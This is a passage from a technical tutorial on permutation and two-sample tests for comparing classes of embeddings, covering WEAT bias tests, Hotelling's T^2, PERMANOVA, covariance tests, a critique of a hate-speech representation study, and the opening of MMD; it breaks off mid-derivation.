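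For 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5%. For 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, which hardly matters in a single test. But Phipson and Smyth work in genomics, where one study may test 30,000 genes. With 1,000 shuffles per gene and no real effects, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero, which would stay zero after any correction for the number of tests. A researcher who tests every coordinate of an embedding has the same problem. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) reaches the same formula by counting the original labelling as one of the shuffles.

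With $B$ shuffles, the smallest p-value the test can produce is $1/(B+1)$. More shuffles lower this minimum only until they cover every distinct labelling. Two sets of three sentences have 20 labellings, so even the most extreme difference in means has a one-sided p-value of 0.05. The minimum for the distance ratio is 0.1, because swapping the names of the two classes leaves the ratio unchanged.

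### Exchangeability and the unit of shuffling

The argument about ranks requires the pooled data to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but quantities computed from shared data usually are not.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, tested whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. They sampled answers to both prompts, embedded them, and computed two sets of cosine similarities, one among the original answers and one between the original and new answers. The test statistic measures how much these two sets differ. With 20 answers per prompt there are 590 similarities, and each original answer enters 39 of them, so one odd answer distorts 39 similarities. Rauba and colleagues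 therefore shuffled the answers and recomputed the similarities each time. For a healthcare question, telling GPT-4 to act as a comedian or a conference reviewer shifted its answers significantly, while four medical roles did not.

Sentences from one document are a more common source of dependence, since they share a topic and an author. Suppose each class has 8 documents with 25 sentences each, and the statistic is the gap between the class means along one direction. Every sentence's coordinate is the sum of a document part and a sentence part, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes do not differ. The gap then has a standard deviation of

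$$\sqrt{2\left(\tfrac18+\tfrac1{200}\right)}\approx0.51,$$

nearly all of it due to which documents happened to be in which class. Shuffling the 400 sentences one by one breaks up the documents and gives gaps with a standard deviation of only 0.14. An observed gap of 0.5 is therefore quite ordinary, but the sentence-level test gives it a two-sided p-value of about 0.0004. Shuffling whole documents gives about 0.3. At a cut-off of 0.05, the sentence-level test would reject in nearly 60% of such datasets. Collecting more sentences from the same documents makes this worse.

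How the test should shuffle labels depends on whether they vary within documents. If all the sentences in a document have the same label, the test should shuffle labels between whole documents, so that sentences from the same document still share a label. The same applies to the tokens of a text. If every document contains sentences of both classes, the test should shuffle labels only within documents.

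Matched pairs are the smallest case of this second layout. In Agarwal's edited passages, for example, the two members of a pair differ mainly in the words carrying the concept, so the right shuffle swaps the labels within each pair independently with probability 1/2. Ignoring the pairs usually reduces power. With 20 pairs, a shared topic that contributes a standard deviation of 3, separate noise of 1 for each passage, and an observed gap of 1, free shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.3 because the variation between topics is much larger than the gap. Swapping within pairs cancels the topic's contribution and typically gives a p-value below 0.01. There are $2^n$ ways to swap $n$ pairs, so with eight pairs the one-sided p-value can be no lower than 1/256.

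### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known permutation test on embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It takes two equally large sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as career and family words. Each target word gets an association score,

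$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),$$

and the test statistic is the sum of the scores in $X$ minus the sum in $Y$. The null distribution comes from splitting the pooled target words into two equal halves in every possible way. Two sets of eight words have 12,870 such splits. The effect size is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{X}s-\operatorname{mean}_{Y}s}{\operatorname{sd}_{X\cup Y}\,s}.$$

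The standard deviation here covers both sets together, so it grows with the gap between them, and $d$ cannot exceed 2. If the means are $\delta$ apart and the scores within each set have standard deviation $\sigma$, then $d=\delta/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta^2/4}$. Solving for $\delta/\sigma$ gives the values in the last column below, which are on the same scale as the toy model.

| Target words | Attribute words | Words per target set | $d$ | p-value (rounded up) | $\delta/\sigma$ |
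|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | $10^{-7}$ | 2.3 |
| European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | $10^{-8}$ | 2.0 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 1.81 | $10^{-3}$ | 4.3 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 1.2 |

The embeddings were GloVe vectors, which assign each word 300 coordinates based on the words that occur near it in 840 billion tokens of web text. Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests, and all ten showed the association expected from studies of people.

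Caliskan and colleagues stress that the "subjects" in these tests are words, not people. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) add that they cannot observe variation between the people who wrote the text. The prose of both versions describes permuting the attribute words, but the formula splits the target words into two sets and keeps the attribute lists fixed. The p-value therefore accounts for chance in which names fall in which set, but not for chance in the choice of "career" and "family" words.

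The p-value is also a poor measure of the association's strength. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) treats it as a scale of separation, with 0 for perfect separation, 0.5 for none and 1 for perfect separation in the opposite direction. The lower end of this scale has an exact meaning, because when every word in $X$ scores higher than every word in $Y$, the real split has the largest statistic of all. Between the two ends, the p-value also depends on the length of the word lists. For example, the maths and arts effect size of 1.06 would give a p-value below 0.0001 with 25 words per set. Comparing p-values before and after a change to the embeddings makes sense only if the word lists stay the same.

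### Objections to WEAT

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT overestimates bias and that an analyst can get almost any result by choosing the attribute words. In their example, "door" tested as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". They report the maximum effect size magnitude of 2 and a p-value of 0.0 for both comparisons, and call both highly significant.

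The effect sizes are an artefact of using one word per set. With only two scores, the standard deviation is always half the gap between them, so $d$ is 2 or −2 however small the gap is. The p-values come from WEAT's formula, which counts only splits with a statistic strictly greater than the observed one. Two words have only two splits, so when the observed split has the larger statistic, the p-value is 0. Counting the observed split as well, as Phipson and Smyth require, makes it 1/2. The example therefore gives no reason to distrust p-values from longer lists. It does show that changing the attribute words can reverse the result, and the permutation test doesn't account for this source of chance variation.

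Ethayarajh and colleagues also object that word frequency distorts cosine similarity. In GloVe and similar embeddings, frequent words have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose a target word has the same positive dot product with "pleasant" and with a rarer unpleasant word. They count the target word as unbiased, but its cosine similarity with the rarer word is higher because that word's vector is shorter. In WEAT, this error cancels only if both target sets have the same average similarity to the attributes. Their alternative measure takes the dot product of a word's vector with a direction computed from pairs such as "man" and "woman", and does not divide by the length of the word's vector.

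Each score $s(w)$ is a mean over many cosines. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that testing these means discards the variation in the raw data and creates false confidence. To illustrate this, they simulated cosines with no bias and deliberately picked an unusual sample. It had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value, but a plot of the individual cosines showed no clear pattern.

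This objection seems mistaken when applied to the p-value. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report that effect sizes this large are common in their simulated data. But their null model amounts to two sets of eight independent normal scores, and under the t-distribution the chance of an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction is then below 1%. The sample is rare under that model, so a low p-value is correct. Averaging is also safer with real embeddings, because all the cosines for one name share that name's vector and are not independent. The objection is sound for the effect size, however. The simulated cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, but averaging over eight words for each attribute gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.04. An effect size of 1.27 is therefore a gap of only about 0.05 in cosine, which few readers would guess. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also compare stereotyped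 words with neutral control words, which WEAT lacks. With these controls, they usually found no strong reason to claim systematic bias from the short lists in common use.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) adds that changing the variance of the scores changes the effect size even when the groups stay equally separable. It also shows that WEAT can report no bias in embeddings that do contain associations. This can happen if both target sets lean equally towards the male words, for example, because the statistic only compares the sets. *The SAME score* (2022) partly defends WEAT, considering it inadequate for comparing the amount of bias in different embeddings but still useful for showing that bias is present. The original test was designed only to show that bias is present. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*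 (2020), later work turned WEAT from an indicator of bias into a predictor.

### From words to sentences

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended WEAT to sentences by inserting each word into several bland templates, such as "This is ___" and "___ is here". They shuffled the sentences individually. In CBoW, the simplest of their seven models, a sentence's embedding is the average of its word vectors, so sentences built from the same word have nearly identical embeddings.

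The p-value for CBoW's association between maths or arts and gender fell from 0.016 with single words to $10^{-5}$ with sentences, the smallest value the sampling could produce. In a test of whether the model associates women with incompetence, the effect size fell from 1.62 with single words to 0.79 with sentences, but only the sentence result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. May and colleagues note that sentences generally give more significant results and single words larger effects. Counting each word several times would be expected to produce this pattern. Permuting all the sentences built from one word as a block would show how much of the extra significance is real.

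The newer models also gave erratic results. BERT had a p-value of $10^{-5}$ for maths against arts and 0.14 for science against arts, while the first GPT had 0.89 and $10^{-4}$ on the same two tests. May and colleagues suspect that cosine similarity is unsuitable for such models, and warn that a non-significant result is not evidence that a model is unbiased. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) applies it to the final-layer embeddings of large language models.

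### When shuffling tests the wrong hypothesis

Shuffling labels tests the null hypothesis that the two classes have identical distributions. Some questions need a different null hypothesis. For example, testing whether training produced the separation requires a comparison with a network that has random weights. Shuffling can also give a misleading answer to a question about the labels alone if that question concerns only one feature of the distributions.

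Ehara (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, asks whether one word has a broader meaning than another. Each occurrence of a word in a corpus gives one embedding, which Ehara scales to length 1. The mean resultant length

$$r=\Big\lVert\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\Big\rVert$$

is close to 1 if all the embeddings point the same way and falls as they spread out. The null hypothesis is that two words have equal spread, but their embeddings may point in different directions, as those of "colitis" and "debtor" surely do.

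Plain shuffling does not simulate this. Suppose both words have $r=0.8$ and their mean directions are perpendicular. A shuffled group takes about half its points from each word, so its $r$ is about $0.8/\sqrt2=0.57$, and it looks much broader than either word. Ehara argues that this produces false positives. Any such effect is indirect, because both shuffled groups broaden and their difference still centres on zero. But the shuffled differences no longer scatter as they would for two equally broad words, and if they scatter too little, the test rejects too often.

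The repair is to line up the two clouds before shuffling. Let $\hat\mu_x$ and $\hat\mu_y$ be the mean directions, scaled to length 1. Ehara replaces every embedding $x$ of the first word with

$$x'=x-2u\,(u^\top x),\qquad u=\frac{\hat\mu_x-\hat\mu_y}{\lVert\hat\mu_x-\hat\mu_y\rVert}.$$

This is a Householder reflection, which sends $\hat\mu_x$ to $\hat\mu_y$ by mirroring the first cloud in the plane halfway between the two directions. A reflection preserves all distances within the cloud, so the word's $r$ stays the same. Ehara computes the reflection once and then shuffles the aligned embeddings as usual. The test is still approximate, because exchangeability requires the aligned clouds to have the same distribution, and clouds with equal spread can differ in shape.

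Ehara tested the method with ModernBERT on the British National Corpus. He ranked words by spread, treated words at most ten ranks apart as equally broad, and tested 300 pairs at each distance with a cut-off of 0.01. For words ten ranks apart, alignment reduced false positives from 12 pairs (4.0%) to 8 (2.67%). This is the headline improvement of about a third, and the rate is still well above 1%. At the other nine distances, alignment lowered the rate at two, raised it at one and left it unchanged at six. Over all 3,000 pairs, false positives fell from 54 to 51.

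A second experiment used 500 pairs, a cut-off of 0.05 and three combinations of corpus and model. For words 50 frequency ranks apart, which Ehara again treated as equally broad, the rejection rate fell from 3.2–4.0% with plain shuffling to 2.2–2.4% with the aligned test. Plain shuffling was already below 5%, so it showed no excess of false positives. For words 100 ranks apart, where Ehara assumed a real difference, the rate fell from 6.4–9.0% to 4.4–6.2%, so the aligned test also detected fewer of these differences.

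Neither experiment uses pairs known to be equally broad. Words 50 frequency ranks apart may well differ in breadth, and in the first experiment 5 of the 12 "false positives" from plain shuffling were pairs with different numbers of dictionary senses. Ehara did run one check where the null hypothesis is true by construction, by randomly splitting the occurrences of a single word into two groups. The two methods gave almost identical p-values, but both groups already pointed in nearly the same direction, so there was little to align. Simulated clouds with equal spread but different directions would test the alignment step.

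## Tests for differences in mean and covariance

A permutation test can produce a p-value for any statistic, but the choice of statistic determines which differences the test is likely to detect. The most common statistics compare the means of the two classes or their covariance matrices, which describe how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

### From one coordinate to all of them

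For a single coordinate, the usual statistic is F, the ratio of the variation between classes to the variation within them. With two classes, F is the square of the t-statistic. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, use F to train networks by pushing each pair of classes apart on the coordinates that already separate them best. The p-value of F assumes that the coordinate is normally distributed with the same variance in both classes. Ridgeway and Mozer note that unequal variances do little harm when the classes are about the same size.

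A difference spread thinly over many coordinates could escape every one of these single tests. The Mahalanobis distance combines the coordinates:

$$D=\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)}.$$

It measures the gap between the means in standard deviations and gives noisy directions less weight. Theisen and colleagues' formula for the lowest possible error uses the same quantity, so $D=2$ corresponds to a best accuracy of 84%. Hotelling's $T^2$ replaces the true means and covariance with estimates and scales the result by the sample sizes:

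$$T^2=\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)^\top S^{-1}(\bar x_1-\bar x_2),$$

where $S$ is the pooled covariance matrix, which measures scatter around each class's own mean. $T^2$ equals the largest squared t-statistic that any direction in the space can produce. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, a rescaled $T^2$ follows an F distribution, so the p-value needs no shuffling. Stretching a coordinate also leaves $T^2$ unchanged, unlike the distance ratio.

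$S$ has no inverse here because, as with Fisher's ratio, 200 sentences in two classes leave it with zero variance in all but 198 of the 2,880 directions. The variance estimates in those 198 directions are also wrong. In the toy model every direction has variance $\sigma^2$, but the estimates average $14.5\sigma^2$ because all the scatter falls in those 198 directions.

The power of $T^2$ falls as the number of dimensions approaches the number of sentences, even while it is still smaller. Chen and Qin (2010) cite this result, from Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*. For example, with two Gaussian classes of 100 points each and $D=1$, the test detects the difference more than 99% of the time in 10 dimensions. Adding 140 dimensions of pure noise reduces this to about a third.

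### Reducing the dimension or shrinking the covariance

One fix is to project the embeddings onto a few dozen principal components and compute $T^2$ there. This assumes that the classes differ along directions of high variance, and the earlier PCA example shows how this assumption can fail. The analyst must also choose the components without looking at the labels, or repeat the choice in every shuffle.

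A random projection avoids favoring high-variance directions. *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance* (2016) describes a version by Lopes and colleagues that draws one random low-dimensional subspace and applies $T^2$ to the projected data. The projection removes most of the gap along with most of the noise. In the toy model at $\delta=5\sigma$, projecting from 2,880 to 100 dimensions keeps on average 3.5% of the squared gap, which leaves $D$ at about 0.93 and the power a little over one half. A different random draw can also change the test result on the same data.

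Shrinkage keeps all the dimensions and adjusts the covariance estimate instead. Li, Aue and colleagues (2016), in *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's $T^2$ test in high dimension*, replace $S^{-1}$ with $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Adding $\lambda$ to every variance keeps them all above zero. For testing, this is equivalent to using a weighted average of $S$ and the identity matrix, according to *High-dimensional general linear hypothesis tests via non-linear spectral shrinkage* (2018). Averaging helps because large sample variances tend to be too large and small ones too small.

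A small $\lambda$ keeps the test close to Hotelling's, while a large one turns it into a test of plain squared distance, as *Cauchy-Combined Hettmansperger-Randles Location Tests in High Dimensions* (2026) explains. The best value depends on which directions contain the difference, which the analyst does not know in advance, so Li and colleagues combine tests that are optimal against different kinds of difference. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions* (2025) argues that linear shrinkage often cannot capture a complicated pattern of variances because it has at most two adjustable parameters. This seems relevant to language models, whose embeddings often have a few very large variances and thousands of small ones. The theory behind the cut-offs is also delicate, but the analyst can compute them by shuffling the labels instead, provided that $\lambda$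 is fixed beforehand or chosen afresh in each shuffle.

### Doing without the inverse

Bai and Saranadasa took the more drastic step of removing $S^{-1}$ altogether. On its own, the squared distance between the sample means overestimates $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2$, because of the same sampling error that distorted the Davies-Bouldin index. Their statistic subtracts an estimate of this excess:

$$M=\lVert\bar x_1-\bar x_2\rVert^2-\Big(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\Big)\operatorname{tr}S,$$

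where the trace $\operatorname{tr}S$ is the sum of the estimated variances. Bai and Saranadasa assume that the classes share a covariance matrix, that the dimension grows no faster than in proportion to the sample size, and that the largest variance in any direction is small compared with the square root of the dimension.

Chen and Qin noticed that the excess comes entirely from multiplying each point by itself. They write the squared distance as a sum of dot products and leave those terms out:

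$$T_{CQ}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}x_i^\top x_j}{n_1(n_1-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}y_i^\top y_j}{n_2(n_2-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}x_i^\top y_j}{n_1n_2}.$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the embeddings of the two classes. The noise in different sentences is independent and cancels on average, so the expected value is exactly $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2$. The covariance matrices may differ, and the dimension can be arbitrarily large. However, no small group of directions may dominate the variance. With a common covariance matrix, the formal condition is that $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^4)$ becomes negligible compared with $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)^2$. The power at the 0.05 level is then approximately

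$$\Phi\!\left(-1.645+\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}\right).$$

With 100 sentences per class, this test almost always detects the toy model's gap of $5\sigma$. It has 80% power at a gap of $1.9\sigma$, where the best possible classifier is 83% accurate, and 16% power at $1\sigma$.

These figures assume equal variance in all directions. If one irrelevant coordinate has a standard deviation of $100\sigma$, it accounts for nearly all of $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, and the formula gives about 6% power at $5\sigma$, barely above the false-positive rate. The condition on $\Sigma$ also fails, so the 6% is only a rough estimate. Shuffling would still give a valid p-value but would not restore the lost power. Rescaling such coordinates or using a shrunken $T^2$ is a better option.

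### PERMANOVA

PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance) needs only the distances between points. Given $n$ points in $g$ groups, with $d_{ij}$ the distance between points $i$ and $j$, it computes

$$SS_T=\frac1n\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2,\qquad SS_W=\sum_{k=1}^{g}\frac1{n_k}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in k}}d_{ij}^2,$$

$$\text{pseudo-}F=\frac{(SS_T-SS_W)/(g-1)}{SS_W/(n-g)},$$

and compares the result with its values under shuffled labels. For Euclidean distances, $SS_W$ is the total squared distance of the points from their group means, so this is the F ratio again. Other distances are allowed too. For instance, *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) applies PERMANOVA with 999 shuffles to cosine distances between embeddings of a model's reasoning on SAT questions, grouped by socioeconomic class.

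With two classes and Euclidean distance, PERMANOVA's total $SS_T$ stays the same in every shuffle, so its pseudo-F rises exactly when the distance between the sample means rises. The same is true of $M$, and of $T_{CQ}$ if the classes are equally large. A researcher with 100 sentences per class who shuffles the labels will therefore get the same p-value from all three statistics.

When group sizes are unequal, a permutation test for a difference in means can reject because the groups differ in spread. Suppose groups of 8 and 24 have the same mean, but the smaller one has twice the standard deviation. The squared distance between the sample means is then nearly twice as large on average with the real labels as with shuffled ones. In high dimensions, where squared distances vary little around their averages, the test would reject almost every time.

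In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used 51 descriptions of depressive symptoms from clinical instruments (24 somatic, 19 about mood, 8 about suicidality) and looked for the layer of Gemma-3-27B that best separated the three groups. They computed pseudo-F at each of 63 points in the network for eight combinations of distance and normalization. They considered only layers where PERMDISP, a companion permutation test for unequal spread, had a p-value above 0.05. Layer 21 had the greatest separation across several distances.

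The check is sensible but weak, because with eight suicidality descriptions PERMDISP could easily miss a real difference in spread. Zhu and colleagues treat p-values just above 0.05 as weak support. A p-value for the best of 63 layers would also need a correction for choosing among them. The study's most useful lesson may come from its pilot, in which descriptions from one instrument formed a separate region of the space because they were bullet points. Zhu and colleagues then had another model rewrite all the texts in one style.

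### Equal means and linear probes

Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that all the classes have the same mean exactly when no linear probe beats a constant guess. This equivalence, described earlier for cross-entropy, holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. A linear predictor's expected loss is therefore at least what it would be if every embedding were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are equal, this replacement puts every embedding at the same point, and the predictor can only make a constant guess.

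The other direction is easiest to see for two classes and cross-entropy. Start from the best constant guess, which is the share $\pi$ of inputs in class 1, and ask how the expected loss changes as the probe's weights $w$ move away from zero. The gradient there is

$$-\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

If the means differ, a small step in the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant predictor. Equal means and the absence of any such probe are both equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every coordinate. Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT embeddings of short biographies. After they equalized the mean embeddings for men and women, logistic regression identified gender only at chance level, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

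Rejecting equal means therefore shows that the concept is linearly decodable in this sense. But the theorem applies to whole distributions, so a probe fitted to 200 sentences may not find the advantage.

The theorem also does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. In the earlier example with points at −3, 0 and +3, a single threshold beats chance even though the classes have the same mean and differ only in spread. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that AUROC can also beat chance. This is possible because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks pairs of examples. If one class is always at 0, and the other is at −1 with probability 0.9 and at 9 with probability 0.1, both means are 0, but the coordinate with its sign reversed has an AUROC of 0.9.

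### Testing covariances

Differences like these can show up in the covariance matrices. A simple statistic is the Frobenius norm of $\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and shuffling the labels again gives its null distribution. Before shuffling, the analyst has to subtract each class's mean from its embeddings. Otherwise each shuffled group mixes two clouds with different centres, and the gap between the centres adds to its covariance. Ehara's alignment of mean directions solves the same problem for a test of spread. *A robust covariance testing approach for high-throughput data* (2016) avoids it by assuming that the means are zero.

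Dividing the norm by the overall size of the two matrices makes the error worse. In the toy model, two classes with identical covariances and means $40\sigma$ apart have a distance ratio of about 1.13. With 100 points per class, the norm of the difference divided by the average norm of the two estimated matrices is about 1.39 from sampling noise alone. In the uncentred shuffles, the gap between the means enters both matrices and inflates the divisor, so the statistic is only about 0.89. The test would give $p<0.001$ for a difference in covariance that does not exist. Centring each class first returns the shuffled values to about 1.39.

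### Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee's study

The September 2026 study by Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee compares means and covariances. It covers two image networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, using 100 examples per class.

In the image networks, cats, dogs and cars formed distinct regions, with cats and dogs closer to each other than to cars. Two concepts missing from the networks' training labels, electron microscopy and the Indian floor patterns called rangoli, had much less coherent representations. Predictions for these images were also more varied, with the five most common labels covering 37–63% of them, compared with 89–99% for the familiar concepts. Road images from India and Turkey differed measurably from each other, but images of sleeping and standing cats did not.

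For the language models, Ponde and colleagues compared the average cosine distance between classes with the average distance within them. Computer science and Shakespeare were well separated, information security and the theory of computation were closer together, and the ratio for hateful and non-hateful tweets was close to 1 in both models. They then computed a normalized Frobenius norm of the covariance difference, $\tilde F$, and compared it with values from 1,000 shuffles. They also calculated a Gaussian version of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two distributions are, and split it into parts due to the means and the covariances.

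| Concept pair | Model | $\tilde F$ | p-value | Covariance share of divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.238 | <0.001 | 43% |
| Computer science, Shakespeare | BERT-large | 1.267 | <0.001 | 40% |
| Information security, theory of computation | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.268 | <0.001 | 44% |
| Information security, theory of computation | BERT-large | 1.195 | <0.001 | 47% |
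| Hateful, non-hateful tweets | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.416 | 0.025 | 93–94% |
| Hateful, non-hateful tweets | BERT-large | 0.492 | 0.130 | 93–94% |

Finally, they put an instruction such as "Classify this text as hate speech or not hate speech:" before every sentence and left the instruction's tokens out of the average. For the tweets, $\tilde F$ fell to 0.389 in GPT-OSS-20B ($p=0.058$) and 0.483 in BERT-large ($p=0.165$). For computer science and Shakespeare in GPT-OSS-20B, it fell to 1.157 but remained significant ($p<0.001$). Ponde and colleagues suggest that the shared prompt pulls all embeddings towards one region and removes the tweets' weak signal. They conclude that neither the location nor the shape of the two tweet distributions reliably indicates the class.

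### Was the hate-speech separation really absent?

Ponde and colleagues tested the covariances by shuffling labels but did not test the means for significance. They inferred the collapse in location from a ratio near 1, which can occur even when a flat boundary separates the classes almost perfectly. PERMANOVA on the distance matrices they had already computed would have given a p-value for the means, and the equal class sizes would have largely protected it from errors caused by unequal spread.

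Sampling error could account for the 93–94% covariance share of the divergence, which Ponde and colleagues take as confirmation that the means contribute essentially nothing. Covariance matrices have far more entries than mean vectors, and sampling error in every entry adds to the covariance part. For two large samples from the same Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, noise alone gives that part a share of about $(d+1)/(d+3)$, or 94% in 30 dimensions. If the calculation used full covariance matrices, the reported share is therefore roughly what one would expect from identical distributions, and it is also compatible with a modest difference in means.

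The covariance results for the academic pairs depend on whether each class was centred before the shuffles. If not, the large gaps between the means could have produced the p-values below 0.001. The tweets would have been barely affected because their means are much closer, so this artefact alone could explain why the results are strong for the academic pairs and weak for the tweets. A real difference in covariance between Shakespeare and textbook definitions is also quite plausible. The study's code is public, and rerunning the test on centred embeddings would settle the matter.

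The sizes of $\tilde F$ are also hard to compare. Ponde and colleagues describe the covariance difference for the tweets as three times smaller than for the academic pairs. However, with 100 points per class and the average norm as divisor, identical distributions would give an $\tilde F$ of about 0.45 if the variance were spread equally over ten directions, and 1.39 if it were spread over 2,880. Each value should therefore be compared with the values from its own shuffles. On that comparison, the tweets in GPT-OSS-20B are borderline, because their p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after correction for the six tests in the table.

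With the prompt, $\tilde F$ fell by the same 6.5% for the tweets and for computer science against Shakespeare in GPT-OSS-20B. A change from $p=0.025$ to $p=0.058$ is too small to show that the prompt erased anything specific to hate speech. The proposed explanation is also incomplete, because if the prompt pulled all embeddings towards one point by the same factor, the covariance difference and the divisor would shrink in proportion and $\tilde F$ would stay the same.

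Sample size is a more serious problem for the comparisons of individual neurons, which sort activations into 50-bin histograms and calculate the KL divergence between them. With 100 examples, a bin holds two on average. Under the usual large-sample approximation, two samples from the same distribution have an expected divergence of $49/100=0.49$ nats (a unit of information), about as much as moving the mean of a Gaussian by one standard deviation. The approximation is crude with so few points per bin, and the result depends heavily on how the analyst handles empty bins. The ranking of concept pairs may well be right, but the values mean little without a shuffled baseline.

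The labels also add noise. Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, labelled 352 of 3,000 tweets as hateful or offensive, counting name-calling such as "Dementia Joe". The hateful class also includes the tweet "Worship of dictator trump". In a first round, two annotators agreed no better than chance. After Grimminger and Klinger improved the guidelines, the final check gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One annotator then labelled the whole corpus. If both annotators in the final check called 11.7% of tweets hateful, as in the full corpus, each would have rejected about a third of the other's hateful labels. Errors at that rate would shrink the gap between the class means by almost 40%.

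Still, the tweets contain a usable signal. Grimminger and Klinger fine-tuned a smaller BERT model that identified 54% of the hateful tweets in a test set and correctly classified 94% of the others as not hateful, which would be 74% accuracy on balanced classes. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so this result does not show that the original ones separate the classes. But it makes it more plausible that noisy labels and an insensitive statistic partly explain the apparent collapse.

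Ponde and colleagues call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive". They list several limitations: 100 samples per class, four architectures, a single hate-speech dataset, a single prompt template for each pair, and an analysis limited to the final layer and mostly to means and covariances. They also say that a lack of separation does not make classification impossible. For the tweets, their data show only that average distances barely distinguish the two classes and that the evidence for a difference in covariance is weak. They did not test whether the means differ.

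## Tests for any difference in distribution

Two classes can have the same mean and covariance matrix and still differ, for example if one forms two tight clusters and the other a single broad cloud. Several tests can detect any difference between $P$ and $Q$, given enough data. The best known uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) turned into a general method in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*.

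### From average features to MMD

Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, derive MMD from a comparison of averages. Convert each point $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, average the features within each class, and take the squared distance between the two averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\lVert \mathbb E\,\phi(X)-\mathbb E\,\phi(Y)\rVert^2 .$$

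If $\phi(x)=x$, this only compares the means, so it is zero for the earlier example where class A is at −3 and +3 and class B is at 0. Adding $x^2$ as a second feature reveals the difference, because its average is 9 in class A and 0 in class B. But other distributions have the same averages for both features and differ in the average of $x^3$ or $x^4$, so a list of features that detects every difference would have to be infinite.

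A kernel makes an infinite list manageable. It is a function $k(x,y)$ that measures the similarity of two points and equals the dot product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(y)$ for some list of features. Multiplying out the square leaves only dot products, so the features themselves drop out:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X,X'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $Y,Y'$ from $Q$. This is the average similarity within each class, added together, minus twice the average similarity between classes.

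The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\gamma^2)$. It is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\gamma$. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so the MMD is zero only if $P=Q$. With the linear kernel $x^\top y$, the MMD compares only means, so it can be zero even when $P$ and $Q$ differ. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic either, because it cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differently heavy tails.

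For samples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the unbiased estimate is

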